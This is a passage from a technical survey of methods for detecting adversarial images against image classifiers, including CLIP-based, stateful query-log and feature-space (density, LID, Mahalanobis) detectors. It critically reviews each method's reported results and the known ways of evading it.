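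Meng and Chen acknowledge that this test is weak when the reconstruction error is small, so they add a second test. It runs the classifier on the image and on its reconstruction, then measures how far the two probability vectors diverge. This is much like feature squeezing, with the autoencoder as the squeezer. They used both tests on CIFAR-10 but only reconstruction error on MNIST, so only the MNIST results apply to a detector that never consults the classifier.

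Even the MNIST results combine detection with correct classification, so they are not detection rates. When MagNet doesn't flag an image, it passes a reconstruction to the classifier instead of the original. Meng and Chen count an attack as defeated if MagNet flags the image or the classifier labels the reconstruction correctly. By this measure, MagNet defeated more than 99% of the images from nine attacks and 92% from the tenth, the L0 version of Carlini-Wagner. The count also includes images that never fooled the classifier. For example, the unprotected classifier correctly labeled 96.8% of the images made with the fast gradient sign method at an L∞ limit of 0.005.

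On CIFAR-10, Meng and Chen varied the confidence κ of the Carlini-Wagner attack. At low confidence, reconstruction corrected most of the labels and the detectors contributed little. At high confidence, most of the defense's success came from the detectors. Meng and Chen attribute this to the larger reconstruction error of images further from natural ones. Detectors that look for unstable labels work better against low-confidence attacks than high-confidence ones.

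### A small network trained on another network's attacks

Moitra, Kim and Panda (2022), in *Adversarial Detection without Model Information*, do use adversarial samples, but they make them by attacking a substitute classifier of their own. Their detector is a separate network with three convolutional layers. For each layer it computes an energy, the average magnitude of the layer's outputs:

energy = (1/*n*) Σᵢ |*zᵢ*|

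Training pushes the energy of clean images towards 0.1 and that of adversarial images towards a higher target λ:

- loss for a clean image = (energy − 0.1)²
- loss for an adversarial image = (energy − λ)²

The team trains one layer at a time and freezes it before training the next, with λ at 0.9, 1.3 and 2.3 for the three layers. This widens the gap in energy from layer to layer. The suspicion score is the energy of the last layer, and the team sets the threshold so that 5% of a sample of 200 clean images score above it.

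Moitra and colleagues tested the detector on CIFAR-100 (small photographs in 100 classes), with a VGG19 network as the protected classifier. When the attacks targeted VGG19 directly, the reported AUC was 97% to 98% for the fast gradient sign method and projected gradient descent, and about 80% for Carlini-Wagner, Square and AutoAttack. For FAB, which searches for the smallest change that alters the label, the AUC was 50%, or chance level.

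These AUCs appear to be calculated at a single threshold, because they vary with the percentile used to set it, which a true AUC can't do. It also fits that none of the reported values exceeds 98%, since a detector that catches every attack and wrongly flags 5% of clean images would score (100% + 95%) / 2 = 97.5% at a single threshold. With the same 5% of clean images flagged, an AUC of 79% would mean that the detector catches about 63% of attacks. The error rates are roughly consistent with this. The Carlini-Wagner attack fooled the classifier on every image, and 39% of the images also got past the detector, so it caught 61%.

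The paper claims that the detector needs 10 to 100 times fewer parameters and operations than all earlier ones. Its own comparison on CIFAR-10 supports this for parameters but not for operations. Leaving out feature squeezing, which it lists at ten billion of each, the figures are:

| | This detector | Five earlier detectors | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 5,900 | 64,000 to 525,000 | 11 to 89 times |
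| Operations | 500,000 | 477,000 to 6.04 million | None to 12 times |

When trained on Tiny-ImageNet, the detector also worked on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 after the team reset its threshold with 200 clean images from the new dataset.

### Borrowing the features of a pre-trained encoder

More recent detectors start from a large pretrained network. One such network, CLIP, converts images and texts into vectors in a shared space, where an image lies close to texts that describe it. The Prediction Inconsistency Detector can use CLIP as a second classifier. Krakover, Levi and colleagues (2026) found in *A Classifier-Agnostic Zero-Shot Adversarial Attack Detection via CLIP* that even attacks too small to see shift an image's vector. Their detector, A4D, measures the shift with ten phrases, such as "An image with noise" and "An image with corrupted pixels".

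A4D computes the cosine similarity between the image's vector and the vector of each phrase. It then standardises the ten similarities with the mean and standard deviation from 200 clean images. If clean images have an average similarity of 0.20 to a phrase, with a standard deviation of 0.01, an image with a similarity of 0.23 gets a value of 3. The suspicion score is a weighted sum of the ten values. The weights come from principal component analysis, which finds the combination that varies most among the clean images.

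Attacks may not move images in the direction in which clean images vary most, so this choice of weights is not guaranteed to work well, but it worked slightly better than the alternatives. With the DeiT-Small classifier, A4D's average AUC was 92.5%, compared with 91.0% for a version that averaged the scores for the ten phrases.

Krakover and colleagues tested A4D against attacks on four classifiers, with an L∞ limit of 8/255 for every attack except Carlini-Wagner and DeepFool, which have no fixed limit. The AUCs, in per cent, were:

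| Attack | Wide ResNet | ResNet34 | DeiT-Small | ConvNeXt-Tiny |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast gradient sign method | 99.64 | 94.70 | 99.24 | 93.80 |
| Projected gradient descent | 99.67 | 98.01 | 98.16 | 95.38 |
| Basic iterative method | 99.44 | 96.27 | 97.76 | 83.18 |
| AutoAttack | 99.75 | 96.79 | 98.39 | 97.87 |
| Square | 93.61 | 95.57 | 97.84 | 98.24 |
| Carlini-Wagner | 78.03 | 86.27 | 77.31 | 62.83 |
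| DeepFool | 77.55 | 85.64 | 78.62 | 63.47 |
| Average | 92.53 | 93.32 | 92.47 | 84.97 |

A4D doesn't need access to the classifier, but its accuracy depends on which classifier the attacker targets, because the same attack changes an image differently for different networks. Carlini-Wagner and DeepFool were the hardest attacks to detect on all four classifiers. Krakover and colleagues found that the changes these two attacks make tend to follow the edges in the image, while those from the other attacks are closer to random noise. The two attacks are also designed to make very small changes, and the experiment doesn't separate the effect of size from that of texture.

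The authors call A4D "zero-shot" because it fits its score to clean images only. But they hand-picked the phrases based on validation performance, and they used adversarial images to choose how to combine the similarities. The wording of the phrases matters a great deal, since "An image with noise" separates clean from adversarial images while "A noisy image" barely does. The validation results for DeiT-Small also match the main results to two decimal places for all seven attacks. This suggests that the authors used the same images to design and test the detector, in which case the AUCs are probably somewhat optimistic.

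Krakover and colleagues believed theirs was the first attempt to use CLIP for this task, but Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Unleashing the Power of Pre-trained Encoders for Universal Adversarial Attack Detection*, had used it the year before. They keep CLIP itself fixed and train two small additions. One is an adapter *A*, which adjusts CLIP's image vector *f*:

*f*\* = α*A*(*f*) + (1 − α)*f*

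The other addition is a set of learned vectors that replace hand-written phrases before the words "Clean" and "Adversarial". The detector compares the image with both texts and combines the results from the two additions.

Zhang and colleagues trained this detector on 1,999 clean faces and 8,000 adversarial ones, 1,000 from each of eight attacks, although they present it as a model of what clean images look like. Its accuracy against the same eight attacks was between 99.80% and 99.87%.

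They also trained the detector on one attack at a time and tested it on the others. It usually did well, but the version trained on the fast gradient sign method did worse on TIPIM, an attack designed to hide a person's identity from face recognition. Accuracy was 94.5%, but macro-F1 fell to 84.4%. F1 combines the share of a class that the detector finds with the share of its verdicts for that class that are right, and macro-F1 averages this over the two classes. The two results imply that the rarer class made up only about 7% of the test images and had an F1 of about 72%, so overall accuracy stayed high despite poor performance on that class.

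### Whose features does the detector read?

A4D maps clean and adversarial images in a feature space, but it is a black-box detector because the features come from CLIP, not the protected classifier. Moitra and colleagues' detector is also black-box, because it reads the activations of its own three layers. A detector can therefore be feature-based without being white-box. A customer who sees only a hosted model's labels, or none of its outputs, can still run A4D, and the model's owner can replace the model without changing the detector.

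The same detection method can be black-box or white-box, depending on which network it uses. Rojas (2025), in *Unsupervised adversarial attack detection via student–teacher-based anomaly detection*, trains several student networks on clean images to imitate the features of a teacher, a pre-trained ResNet-18. Because the students are not trained on adversarial images, they should imitate the teacher less well on them, and the size of the mismatch is the suspicion score. This detector is black-box if the teacher is a separate network, but needs white-box access if the teacher is the protected classifier. *Detecting Adversarial Images through Response Profiles of Vision-Language Models* (2026) describes a detector built on CLIP-style models, and the access it needs also depends on whether such a model is the one being protected.

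Features borrowed from another model can be less informative than the classifier's own. Krakover and colleagues compared A4D with the Mahalanobis score, a distance computed from the classifier's activations. On ConvNeXt-Tiny, the Mahalanobis score had an average AUC of 88.9% over the six attacks on which they tested both methods, compared with 82.8% for A4D. A4D had the higher average on the other three classifiers.

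### Harmless changes and harmful ones

Meng and Chen define an input as adversarial if the classifier's label disagrees with human judgement and the input did not arise naturally. A detector that never consults the classifier can check only the second condition. If an altered image fools one classifier but not another, the detector gives it the same score for both, so its result must be wrong for one of them.

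This happened often in one test by Moitra and colleagues, who used projected gradient descent on a MobileNet-v2 network and gave the altered images to VGG19. VGG19 mislabelled 54% of them, not much more than the 41% of clean images it got wrong. The detector's AUC was nonetheless 97%. On the single-threshold reading, it flagged about 99% of the altered images, including nearly all of the 46% that VGG19 labelled correctly.

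An operator who wants to identify attackers may also want to catch failed attempts, but cameras, image compression and editing software make harmless changes to images too. Moitra and colleagues' detector scored 98% on images with random Gaussian noise. They count this noise as an attack, although adding it requires no knowledge of any classifier. The noise was strong enough for VGG19 to mislabel 77% of the images, so this test doesn't show how the detector handles milder noise.

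The other experiments provide little evidence about harmless changes. Kherchouche and colleagues kept only the attacks that fooled the classifier. Zhang and colleagues don't name the classifier that their attacks targeted. Krakover and colleagues compare attacked images with clean ones, not with ordinary grainy photographs. Several of A4D's phrases describe noise or damage in general, so the detector could well flag a grainy photograph that the classifier labels correctly.

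These detectors can also miss harmful changes, because a very small change can flip a label and leave almost no trace in the image. This is why Moitra and colleagues' detector did no better than chance against FAB and A4D did poorly against DeepFool. Feature squeezing, which does consult the classifier, has nearly the opposite strengths. On CIFAR-10, it did far better against the Carlini-Wagner L2 attack than against the fast gradient sign method, which Kherchouche and colleagues' detector detected every time.

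## Can a detector catch an attack from the sequence of queries?

The detectors described so far judge each input on its own. A service that hosts a classifier can also log the queries it receives and look for signs that someone is constructing an adversarial input, a method called stateful detection. Most versions compare only the inputs, so they don't need access to the classifier's internal features.

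Tests of these detectors measure how many attacks they detect, what share of an attack's queries they flag, and how often attacks succeed anyway. These measures differ from the detection rate defined earlier because the detectors look for the attacker's search for an adversarial input rather than the finished input.

### Why an attacker's queries look alike

An attacker without the classifier's gradient has to use queries to learn how the output changes around a particular image. The label-only version of NES, an attack that estimates the gradient in this way, shows why this takes so many queries. It starts from a picture of the target class, the one it wants the classifier to report, and gradually moves that picture towards the original image while keeping the target label. To choose each step, it makes four noisy copies of the current picture. A single label gives little information about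 the classifier's confidence, so the attack queries 50 random neighbours of each copy and counts how many get the target label. One step therefore takes 200 queries, and no pixel value in a neighbour differs from its copy by more than 0.001.

The Boundary Attack moves along the edge of the wrong class in small steps, without estimating a gradient, and this also produces a long run of similar images. In *Stateful Detection of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks* (Chen, Carlini and Wagner, 2019), NES took an average of 325,200 queries to make one adversarial image on CIFAR-10, and the Boundary Attack took 14,720. *Blacklight* (Li, Shan and colleagues, 2020) found that consecutive attack queries on ImageNet were 20 to 380 times closer together than random pairs of photographs.

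### Distance to the nearest past queries

Chen and colleagues built the first detector to use this pattern against adversarial inputs. It works in four steps:

1. For each account, the service stores a short encoding of every query, either for a fixed time or up to a fixed number of queries.
2. When a new query arrives, the detector finds the *k* = 50 most similar stored queries and averages their distances from the new one.
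3. If the average is below a threshold, the detector flags the query as part of an attack.
4. The service cancels the account and clears its log.

The encoder is a small convolutional network, separate from the protected classifier, that turns each image into 256 numbers. Its training uses pairs of images. One pair consists of an image and an altered copy of it, for example rotated, shifted or brightened, and the other pair consists of two different images. With *e* for an encoding, the loss is

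‖*eᵢ* − *eₚ*‖² + max(0, *m*² − ‖*eⱼ* − *eₙ*‖²)

The first term pulls the image *i* and its altered copy *p* together. The second pushes the different images *j* and *n* apart until the distance between them is at least *m* = √10 (about 3.16). Pixel distance would be easier to compute, but a slight rotation changes it a lot, so an attacker could disguise similar queries by rotating them.

A larger *k* allows a looser threshold at the same false-positive rate, but the benefit levels off at around 50, and the detector can't flag anything until it has *k* past queries to compare. The team set the threshold so that it would flag 0.1% of the CIFAR-10 training images if they arrived in random order. That rate would be low for a detector that judges each input separately, but it is high for this one because a flag cancels the account. If false alarms were independent, an honest customer would have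 a 63% chance of losing the account within 1,000 queries. The risk is probably lower for customers who send varied photographs, because most accounts have a shorter history than the 50,000 training images, so fewer images would resemble each other by chance.

The team tested standard attacks and attacks adapted to the detector. The adapted attacks mostly use query blinding, the paper's term for altering each query before sending it so that the queries look less alike but their labels remain informative. The last column gives the number of queries per detection.

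| Attack | Success rate | Queries | Detections | Queries per detection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NES, standard | 100% | 325,200 | 6,377 | 51 |
| Boundary Attack, standard | 100% | 14,720 | 288 | 51 |
| NES with random brightness changes | 55% | 13,500 | 264 | 51 |
| NES with a trained autoencoder | 76% | 13,400 | 97 | 138 |
| Attack on a locally trained substitute | 14% | 8,192 | 82 | 100 |

The standard attacks always succeed in the end, but the attacker loses an account with each detection. The detector needs 50 past queries, and its log starts empty after each detection, so it can detect an attack at most once every 51 queries. The number of accounts needed is therefore roughly the number of queries divided by 51, and an attack that needs fewer queries also needs fewer accounts.

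The encoder matters most against the autoencoder attack, which triggered 97 detections when the detector used the encoder and only 12 when it compared pixels directly. An attacker could avoid bans by waiting for the log to expire before each query that would trigger a detection. Chen and colleagues calculate that with a 100-hour log, 97 such waits would take over a year.

These results apply to services that return only labels. The team also devised an attack that used the returned probabilities and defeated the detector.

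### Hashed segments of an image

An account ban deters only attackers who find accounts expensive. Li and colleagues assume that an attacker can open as many as needed, so their detector, Blacklight, compares each query with those of all users and refuses suspicious queries instead of banning anyone. It makes a fingerprint of each image:

1. Round every pixel value to coarse steps, 50 apart on the 0-to-255 scale.
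2. Lay the values out in one long row and take every run of 20 neighbouring values (50 for MNIST and ImageNet). The 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image give 3,053 overlapping segments.
3. Convert each segment to a hash, a number that changes completely if any value in the segment changes and that nobody can feasibly convert back. A secret random value, the salt, goes into every hash.
4. Keep the top 50 hashes in numerical order.

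If the new fingerprint shares more than 25 hashes with any stored one, the service refuses the query. Without the salt, an attacker can't work out which segments the fingerprint includes. The service periodically clears the store and changes the salt, for instance once a day.

A rough calculation shows why similar images match. Suppose every pixel value moves by 0.001, which is about a quarter of a unit on the 0-to-255 scale. If the values are spread evenly between the rounding steps, each has a 0.5% chance of rounding differently, so a segment of 20 stays the same with probability 0.995²⁰, or about 90%. Around 45 of the 50 hashes should then match.

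Li and colleagues compared Blacklight with the 2019 detector on CIFAR-10. Each cell in the table gives the 2019 detector's result and then Blacklight's. ECO is a score-based attack that searches without estimating gradients, and HopSkipJump is a faster, later version of the Boundary Attack.

| Attack | Share of attack queries flagged | Queries until first detection | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
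| NES, using scores | 1.8% / 98.4% | 52 / 2 | 97% / 0% |
| NES, using labels | 1.3% / 98.4% | 52 / 2 | 85% / 0% |
| Boundary Attack | 1.0% / 68.8% | 54 / 28 | 82% / 0% |
| ECO | 1.8% / 99.6% | 53 / 2 | 78% / 0% |
| HopSkipJump | 1.7% / 96.4% | 52 / 6 | 100% / 0% |

The comparison favours Blacklight, because the simulated attacker continues after every detection at no cost, while the 2019 detector relies on making each detection expensive. The 2019 detector also flags at most one query in 51, or about 2%. But if accounts are cheap, the comparison is realistic, and answering the other 50 queries gives the attacker nearly everything they need.

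Blacklight also detected every attack on MNIST, ImageNet and a set of traffic signs, and no attack succeeded within 100,000 queries. Its false-positive rate was below 0.1%. An attacker who stopped at each refusal and resumed after the daily reset would have needed 1,092 days to complete the fastest attack.

### Attacks that learn from refusals

Later attacks got around this protection. In *Stateful Defenses for Machine Learning Models Are Not Yet Secure*, Feng, Hooda and colleagues (2023) observed that every refusal or ban reveals something about which queries the detector classifies as similar. They modified six query-based attacks to adjust their queries after each refusal or ban. The table gives the range of success rates across the six attacks before and after the modification. PIHA is a detector much like Blacklight but with a different kind of hash, and CelebA-HQ is a set of celebrity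 face images.

| Detector | Images | Standard attacks | Modified attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blacklight | CIFAR-10 | 0% | 81% to 99% |
| Blacklight | ImageNet | 0% | 38% to 100% |
| Blacklight | CelebA-HQ | 0% | 73% to 100% |
| PIHA | CIFAR-10 | 0% to 29% | 67% to 99% |
| PIHA | ImageNet | 0% to 28% | 46% to 100% |
| PIHA | CelebA-HQ | 0% to 39% | 70% to 100% |

On CIFAR-10, the successful attacks on Blacklight took between 145 and 3,302 queries on average, depending on the attack. The team estimates that the extra queries cost $1 to $18 at the prices of online services. The attackers do not know in advance which detector is running, or whether there is one, so they know less than the aware attacker defined earlier, who has the detector's parameters.

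Attackers could evade the 2019 detector without modifying their attacks. Standard attacks succeeded at least 98% of the time when spread over 2 to 21 accounts. Chen and colleagues had calculated that their autoencoder attack would need 97. Some of these attacks had an easier task, because they could use the classifier's probabilities or succeed with any wrong label. But HopSkipJump, which used only labels and aimed for a specific wrong class, needed 21 accounts because it took only 1,063 queries.

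Tightening the threshold in response flags more honest customers. When Feng and colleagues lowered the similarity at which Blacklight flags queries, its false-positive rate on about a million small photographs rose from 0.2% to 0.9%, and every modified attack still succeeded more than 63% of the time.

A better measure of similarity might improve this trade-off. *AdvQDet* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) adapts CLIP's image encoder to give similar vectors to altered copies of the same image, including adversarial copies. The paper reports that this detector catches more than 99% of attacks of seven kinds within five queries, and that it withstood three types of adaptive attack. It also suggests that when a query matches an earlier one, the service can return its stored answer instead of refusing the query. The attacker then learns nothing new, and a customer who uploads the same photograph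 twice gets the same label both times.

### The direction of each change

*Mind the Gap* (Park, McLaughlin and Alouani, 2025) describes a detector that looks at how queries change from one to the next instead of how close they are. If *xᵢ* is the latest query, the update is δᵢ = *xᵢ* − *xᵢ*₋₁. The detector computes the cosine of the angle between each update and the one before it. The cosine is 1 if both updates point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they point in opposite directions.

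When an attack estimates a gradient, it typically adds different random noise to the same image, so three consecutive queries might be *x* + *u*₁, *x* + *u*₂ and *x* + *u*₃. Subtracting each query from the next cancels the image and leaves two updates, *u*₂ − *u*₁ and *u*₃ − *u*₂. In thousands of dimensions, random noise vectors are nearly perpendicular and equal in length. If that length is 1, the dot product of the two updates is about −1 and each update has length about √2, so the cosine between them is about −1/(√2 × √2) = −0.5. The cosines for HopSkipJump do peak sharply at −0.5, and those for NES, which samples its noise differently, peak at −0.71. For unrelated photographs, the cosines vary widely.

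The detector, called GWAD, collects the latest 256 cosines in a histogram. A small neural network, trained on ordinary traffic and six attacks, then classifies the histogram. GWAD detected each of the six attacks at least 99.4% of the time, and it detected two attacks that were not in its training data 100% of the time.

The cosine doesn't depend on the length of the updates, so an attacker can't change it by spacing queries further apart. This may explain why GWAD did well against the kind of attack that had defeated Blacklight. Of four modified attacks, three never succeeded against GWAD and one succeeded 5% of the time. The same four attacks succeeded between 71% and 100% of the time against Blacklight and PIHA.

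Attackers can evade GWAD in a different way, by inserting harmless images among the attack queries. It still detected about 80% of attacks with two harmless images per attack query, but almost none with ten. Park and colleagues restored detection to over 99% with a filter that discards any query whose outlines don't resemble those of a recent one. But the filter again relies on similarity between queries, and their main experiments test the modified attacks only on GWAD without the filter. An attacker who both spaces out the queries and adds harmless ones could be harder to catch than either test suggests.

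Traffic from other customers would dilute an attack in the same way. The service could track each account's queries separately, but an attacker could then split the attack across accounts, as with the 2019 detector.

### Honest customers with similar images

Many legitimate customers also send long runs of near-identical images. A fixed security camera does so all day. Park and colleagues measured how often three detectors raised false alarms on ordinary images with different degrees of similarity:

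| Images | Blacklight | PIHA | GWAD |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet photographs in random order | 0.16% | 0.14% | 0.03% |
| Street scenes from a moving car | 2.17% | 1.43% | 0.00% |
| Infrared images from aircraft at night | 16.92% | Not applicable | 1.29% |
| Heads from consecutive film frames | 25.47% | 26.19% | 17.99% |

The rates below 0.2% in the first row, like the low rates in the papers that introduced these detectors, come from collections of unrelated photographs. On film frames, Blacklight would reject one image in four. GWAD does better on every row, but a rate of 18% would still make it unusable for video unless the operator exempted video customers. Attackers could then avoid detection by posing as exempt customers.

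In *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality*, Lee, Fang and Chang (2026) use the classifier's outputs to try to distinguish attacks from streams of camera images. Their detector finds groups of similar queries, then examines how the class probabilities change over time within each group. An attacker chooses each query based on earlier answers, so the probabilities should show a pattern over time. Lee, Fang and Chang expect no such pattern in camera images, because these don't depend on the classifier's answers. But neighbouring frames show nearly the same scene, so their probabilities may well drift together.

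Lee and colleagues report a false-positive rate of at most 6%, compared with 42% for an earlier stateful detector, and a detection rate of up to 100%, compared with 97%. They also report that the detector withstands the modified attacks of 2023. Because the detector doesn't rely on similarity alone, they can set a looser similarity threshold and use the probabilities to remove many of the extra false alarms. The method is still black-box, and the owner can use it even if customers receive only labels. But a false-positive rate of 6% is far above the 0.1% that Blacklight achieved on unrelated images, so the method makes most sense for traffic that already contains many similar images.

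### Attacks that leave no trace in the log

An attacker can prepare an adversarial input on another model and send it to the service once. The log then contains a single query from the attack, with no related queries to compare it to. The attacker can also prepare the input on a copy of the protected classifier, so stateful detection does not protect a model that anyone can download.

Chen et al. and Li et al. both propose to cover this gap by training the classifier on adversarial inputs made with several other networks. In the 2019 tests, this training cut the success rate of fast gradient sign images made with another network from 73.8% to 14.4%, but the classifier's error rate on clean images rose from 7.8% to 14.6%.

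### What the service has to keep

A longer log makes it harder for an attacker to wait for a reset, but the service must store more customer data for longer. Chen and colleagues estimate that 100 hours of encodings would take 5.5 gigabytes for a customer who constantly sends 1,800 queries a minute. A Blacklight fingerprint is 50 hashes of 32 bytes each, so storing a million queries' fingerprints takes about 1.6 gigabytes.

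Neither detector needs to keep the images themselves, which reduces the privacy risk. Blacklight's hashes are especially hard to turn back into images. But any fingerprint that can match similar images also shows when two customers have sent nearly the same one. If all users share one store of fingerprints, a customer whose query is refused may infer that somebody else recently submitted a similar image.

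## How do detectors map clean and adversarial data by distance and density?

The detectors described so far treat the protected classifier as a black box. Feature-space detectors read its activations. Many of them record where clean inputs fall in a layer's feature space, then check whether a new input falls among them.

A layer with 512 activations turns each input into a point with 512 coordinates. Training moves inputs of the same class closer together, because the last layer can separate classes only with flat boundaries. Clean photographs of dogs end up near one another and away from photographs of cats. If an attacker alters a dog photograph until the network labels it "cat", the picture still lacks most of what cat photographs share. The detectors assume that the altered photograph's activations lie outside the cat cluster, or that the training images around it form an unusual pattern.

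Feinman, Curtin and colleagues (2017), in *Detecting Adversarial Samples from Artifacts*, assume that the images of a class lie on a thin, curved surface (a manifold) within the space of all possible images, and that an attack moves an image off this surface. Measuring distance exposes an altered image that lands far from the surface of its new class. An image that lands close to that surface is harder to catch, though the network's uncertainty may still expose it if it is also near the boundary between two classes. An image near the surface but far from the boundary is very hard to detect.

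### Kernel density

Feinman and colleagues measure how densely training images surround an input in the last hidden layer, the one just before the logits. They use only the training images of class *t*, where *t* is the label that the classifier gives the input:

density(*x*) = (1/*n*) Σᵢ exp(−‖φ(*x*) − φ(*xᵢ*)‖² / σ²)

Here φ(*x*) is the vector of activations, and *n* is the number of training images in class *t*. The bandwidth σ sets how quickly a training image's contribution falls with distance. When σ is 1, a training image at distance 0.5 contributes 0.78 to the sum and one at distance 2 contributes 0.02. The suspicion score is the negative logarithm of the density.

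To check the idea, the team tracked a few handwritten digits through each step of the basic iterative method. The density for the original class fell as the density for the wrong class rose, and the two usually crossed at about the step where the label changed. The altered digit moves towards the wrong class's cluster, and the detector relies on the digit stopping before it reaches that cluster.

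### Dropout uncertainty

The companion score uses dropout, a training technique that sets randomly chosen activations to zero so that the network doesn't rely too heavily on any of them. Operators normally switch dropout off after training. Feinman and colleagues leave it on, run each input *T* = 50 times and measure how much the probability vectors *ŷ* vary:

*U*(*x*) = (1/*T*) Σ ‖*ŷᵢ*‖² − ‖(1/*T*) Σ *ŷᵢ*‖²

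If all 50 runs give the first of two classes a probability of 1, *U* is 0. If 25 runs do so and the other 25 give the second class a probability of 1, *U* is 1 − 0.5 = 0.5.

The dropout method resembles the black-box tests that add noise to the image, but it adds noise to the activations, so a customer who can only send queries can't use it. The survey *Adversarial Examples* (2018) describes the need for a network with dropout as a drastic limitation, because newer training techniques often replace dropout.

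Feinman and colleagues compared each adversarial CIFAR-10 image with its original. The table shows how often uncertainty rose and how often density fell. The basic iterative method appears twice, once stopping as soon as the label changes and once continuing for a fixed number of steps.

| Attack | Uncertainty rose | Density fell |
|---|---|---|
| Fast gradient sign method | 74.7% | 70.1% |
| Basic iterative method, stopping at the boundary | 83.4% | 76.4% |
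| Basic iterative method, continuing past it | 4.0% | 98.8% |
| Saliency map attack, which changes a few influential pixels | 93.5% | 91.5% |
| Carlini-Wagner, L0 | 92.9% | 92.4% |

When the attack continues past the boundary, the network nearly always assigns higher confidence to the wrong label than it did to the right one. Feature squeezing failed on ImageNet because wrong labels were stable in the same way. The density still falls, possibly because the attack pushes the activations beyond those of any clean image in the wrong class.

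A detector in real use has no access to the original image, so it has to separate altered images from clean images in general. The team therefore combined both scores in a logistic regression, a simple classifier that weights its inputs and adds them up. Its AUC over all attacks was 92.6% on MNIST, 85.5% on CIFAR-10 and 90.2% on SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers. The images it was supposed to pass included some with random noise as strong as the attacks' changes, so these results also reflect false alarms on harmless noise, unlike many results for detectors that ignore the classifier. But the attackers did not know about the detector, and Carlini and Wagner later found that kernel density fails on CIFAR-10.

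### Local intrinsic dimensionality

An adversarial input can have as many training images nearby as a clean one. In *Characterizing Adversarial Subspaces Using Local Intrinsic Dimensionality*, Ma, Li and colleagues (2018) construct two points that differ only in how their neighbours are arranged. Both have 50 neighbours at an average distance of 0.19, and both have a kernel density of 0.92.

Local intrinsic dimensionality measures that arrangement by how fast the number of neighbours grows with distance. For points spread evenly along a line, doubling the radius around one of them doubles the number of neighbours. On a flat surface it multiplies the number by four, and in a solid by eight. The dimension is the power of two in each case. For a finite sample, Ma and colleagues estimate it from the distances *r*₁ to *r_k* between the input and its *k* nearest neighbours:

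LID = −[ (1/*k*) Σᵢ ln(*rᵢ* / *r_k*) ]⁻¹

Two sets of four invented distances show how it behaves:

| Distances | ln(*rᵢ* / *r*₄) | Average | LID |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3, 4 | −1.39, −0.69, −0.29, 0 | −0.59 | 1.7 |
| 3.4, 3.6, 3.8, 4 | −0.16, −0.11, −0.05, 0 | −0.08 | 12.5 |

In the constructed example, the clean point has an LID of 1.53 and the adversarial point has one of 4.36. The neighbours in the second row all lie at nearly the same distance, as they would around a point in a high-dimensional space. Multiplying every distance by ten changes neither LID, so the score depends on the relative distances, not on how near the neighbours are.

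Ma and colleagues expect high values for adversarial inputs because an attacker can change every pixel independently, which moves the image in directions that clean images don't take. The neighbours of the altered image should then come from more than one class. The detector works in four steps:

1. Draw a batch of 100 clean training images and run them through the classifier.
2. In every layer, compute the L2 distance between the input's activations and those of each image in the batch.
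3. Estimate the LID from the nearest 20 images (30 for SVHN).
4. Combine the estimates, one per layer, into a suspicion score with a logistic regression.

This neighbourhood is not very local. A batch of 100 images from ten classes contains about ten of each, so the nearest 20 must include images from other classes even when the input is clean. This may help explain why the method works with such a small batch. For example, if a clean image has ten neighbours from its own class at distance 1 and ten others at distance 5, its LID is 1.2. An adversarial image between clusters might have ten neighbours at distance 4 and ten at distance 5, which gives an LID of 9.0.

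Ma and colleagues compared LID with the two earlier scores, again with noisy images among those to pass. On CIFAR-10, with each detector trained on the attack it then faced, the AUCs in per cent were:

| Attack | Kernel density | Dropout uncertainty | LID |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single-step gradient attack | 64.9 | 70.5 | 82.4 |
| Basic iterative method, stopping at the boundary | 68.4 | 81.6 | 82.5 |
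| Basic iterative method, continuing past it | 98.7 | 97.3 | 99.8 |
| Saliency map attack | 85.8 | 87.4 | 95.9 |
| Carlini-Wagner, L2 | 91.4 | 91.4 | 98.9 |

LID also performed best on MNIST and SVHN, outperforming a combination of kernel density and dropout uncertainty. A version trained only on the single-step attack still reached an AUC of 82% to 93% on the other four attacks.

### Mahalanobis distance

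Kernel density and LID both use straight-line distance, which treats all directions in the feature space alike, even though a cluster may be wide in one direction and narrow in another. *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks* (Lee et al., 2018) uses the Mahalanobis distance, which scales distance in each direction by the spread of clean data along it.

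Their detector computes the mean μ_c of the activations for each class *c*. It also computes one covariance matrix Σ for all classes, which records how much each activation varies around its class mean and how activations vary together. The squared distance from an input to class *c* is

*d_c*² = (φ(*x*) − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (φ(*x*) − μ_c)

and the suspicion score is the smallest of these over all classes.

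A class might have two uncorrelated activations with mean (0, 0) and variances of 4 and 0.25. The points (2, 0) and (0, 2) are the same straight-line distance from the mean, but their squared Mahalanobis distances are 2²/4 = 1 and 2²/0.25 = 16. They lie one and four standard deviations from the mean, respectively.

Lee and colleagues justify the method by a link with the softmax function. Suppose the activations of each class follow a bell-shaped (Gaussian) distribution and all classes share one covariance and are equally common. The probability of class *c* is then

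exp(−*d_c*²/2) / Σⱼ exp(−*d_j*²/2)

Multiplying out *d_c*² gives one term that is quadratic in the activations. This term is the same for every class, so it cancels, and the rest is linear in the activations, exactly as in an ordinary softmax layer. The cancelled term also shows what a detector can gain from reading activations. In an invented case with two classes:

| Input | Squared distance to class A | Squared distance to class B | Probability of A |
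|---|---|---|---|
| Near class A | 2 | 12 | 99.3% |
| Far from both classes | 102 | 112 | 99.3% |

A detector that receives only probabilities can't tell these inputs apart, but the Mahalanobis score separates them easily.

The link does not prove that real activations are Gaussian, because other distributions can produce the same softmax layer. As support, Lee and colleagues assigned each test image to the class whose mean was nearest in Mahalanobis distance. This was about as accurate as the network's softmax layer on three datasets. Clean images therefore cluster around their class means, but the experiment doesn't show where adversarial images fall.

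The full detector adds two refinements. It computes the score at several layers and takes a weighted sum, with weights from a logistic regression. Before scoring, it also shifts each pixel slightly to bring the input closer to its nearest class, which is the fast gradient sign method in reverse. This step needs gradients as well as activations. Lee and colleagues tested each refinement on unusual rather than adversarial inputs, by showing images of house numbers to a network trained on CIFAR-10. At a false-positive rate of 5%, the detector flagged 54.5% of these images using the last layer alone, 92.3% with the pixel step added, 91.5% with the other layers added, and 96.4% with both.

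The next table gives their AUCs, in per cent, for adversarial CIFAR-10 images and a 34-layer ResNet. The first number in each cell is for a detector trained on the attack it is tested on, and the second is for one trained only on the fast gradient sign method.

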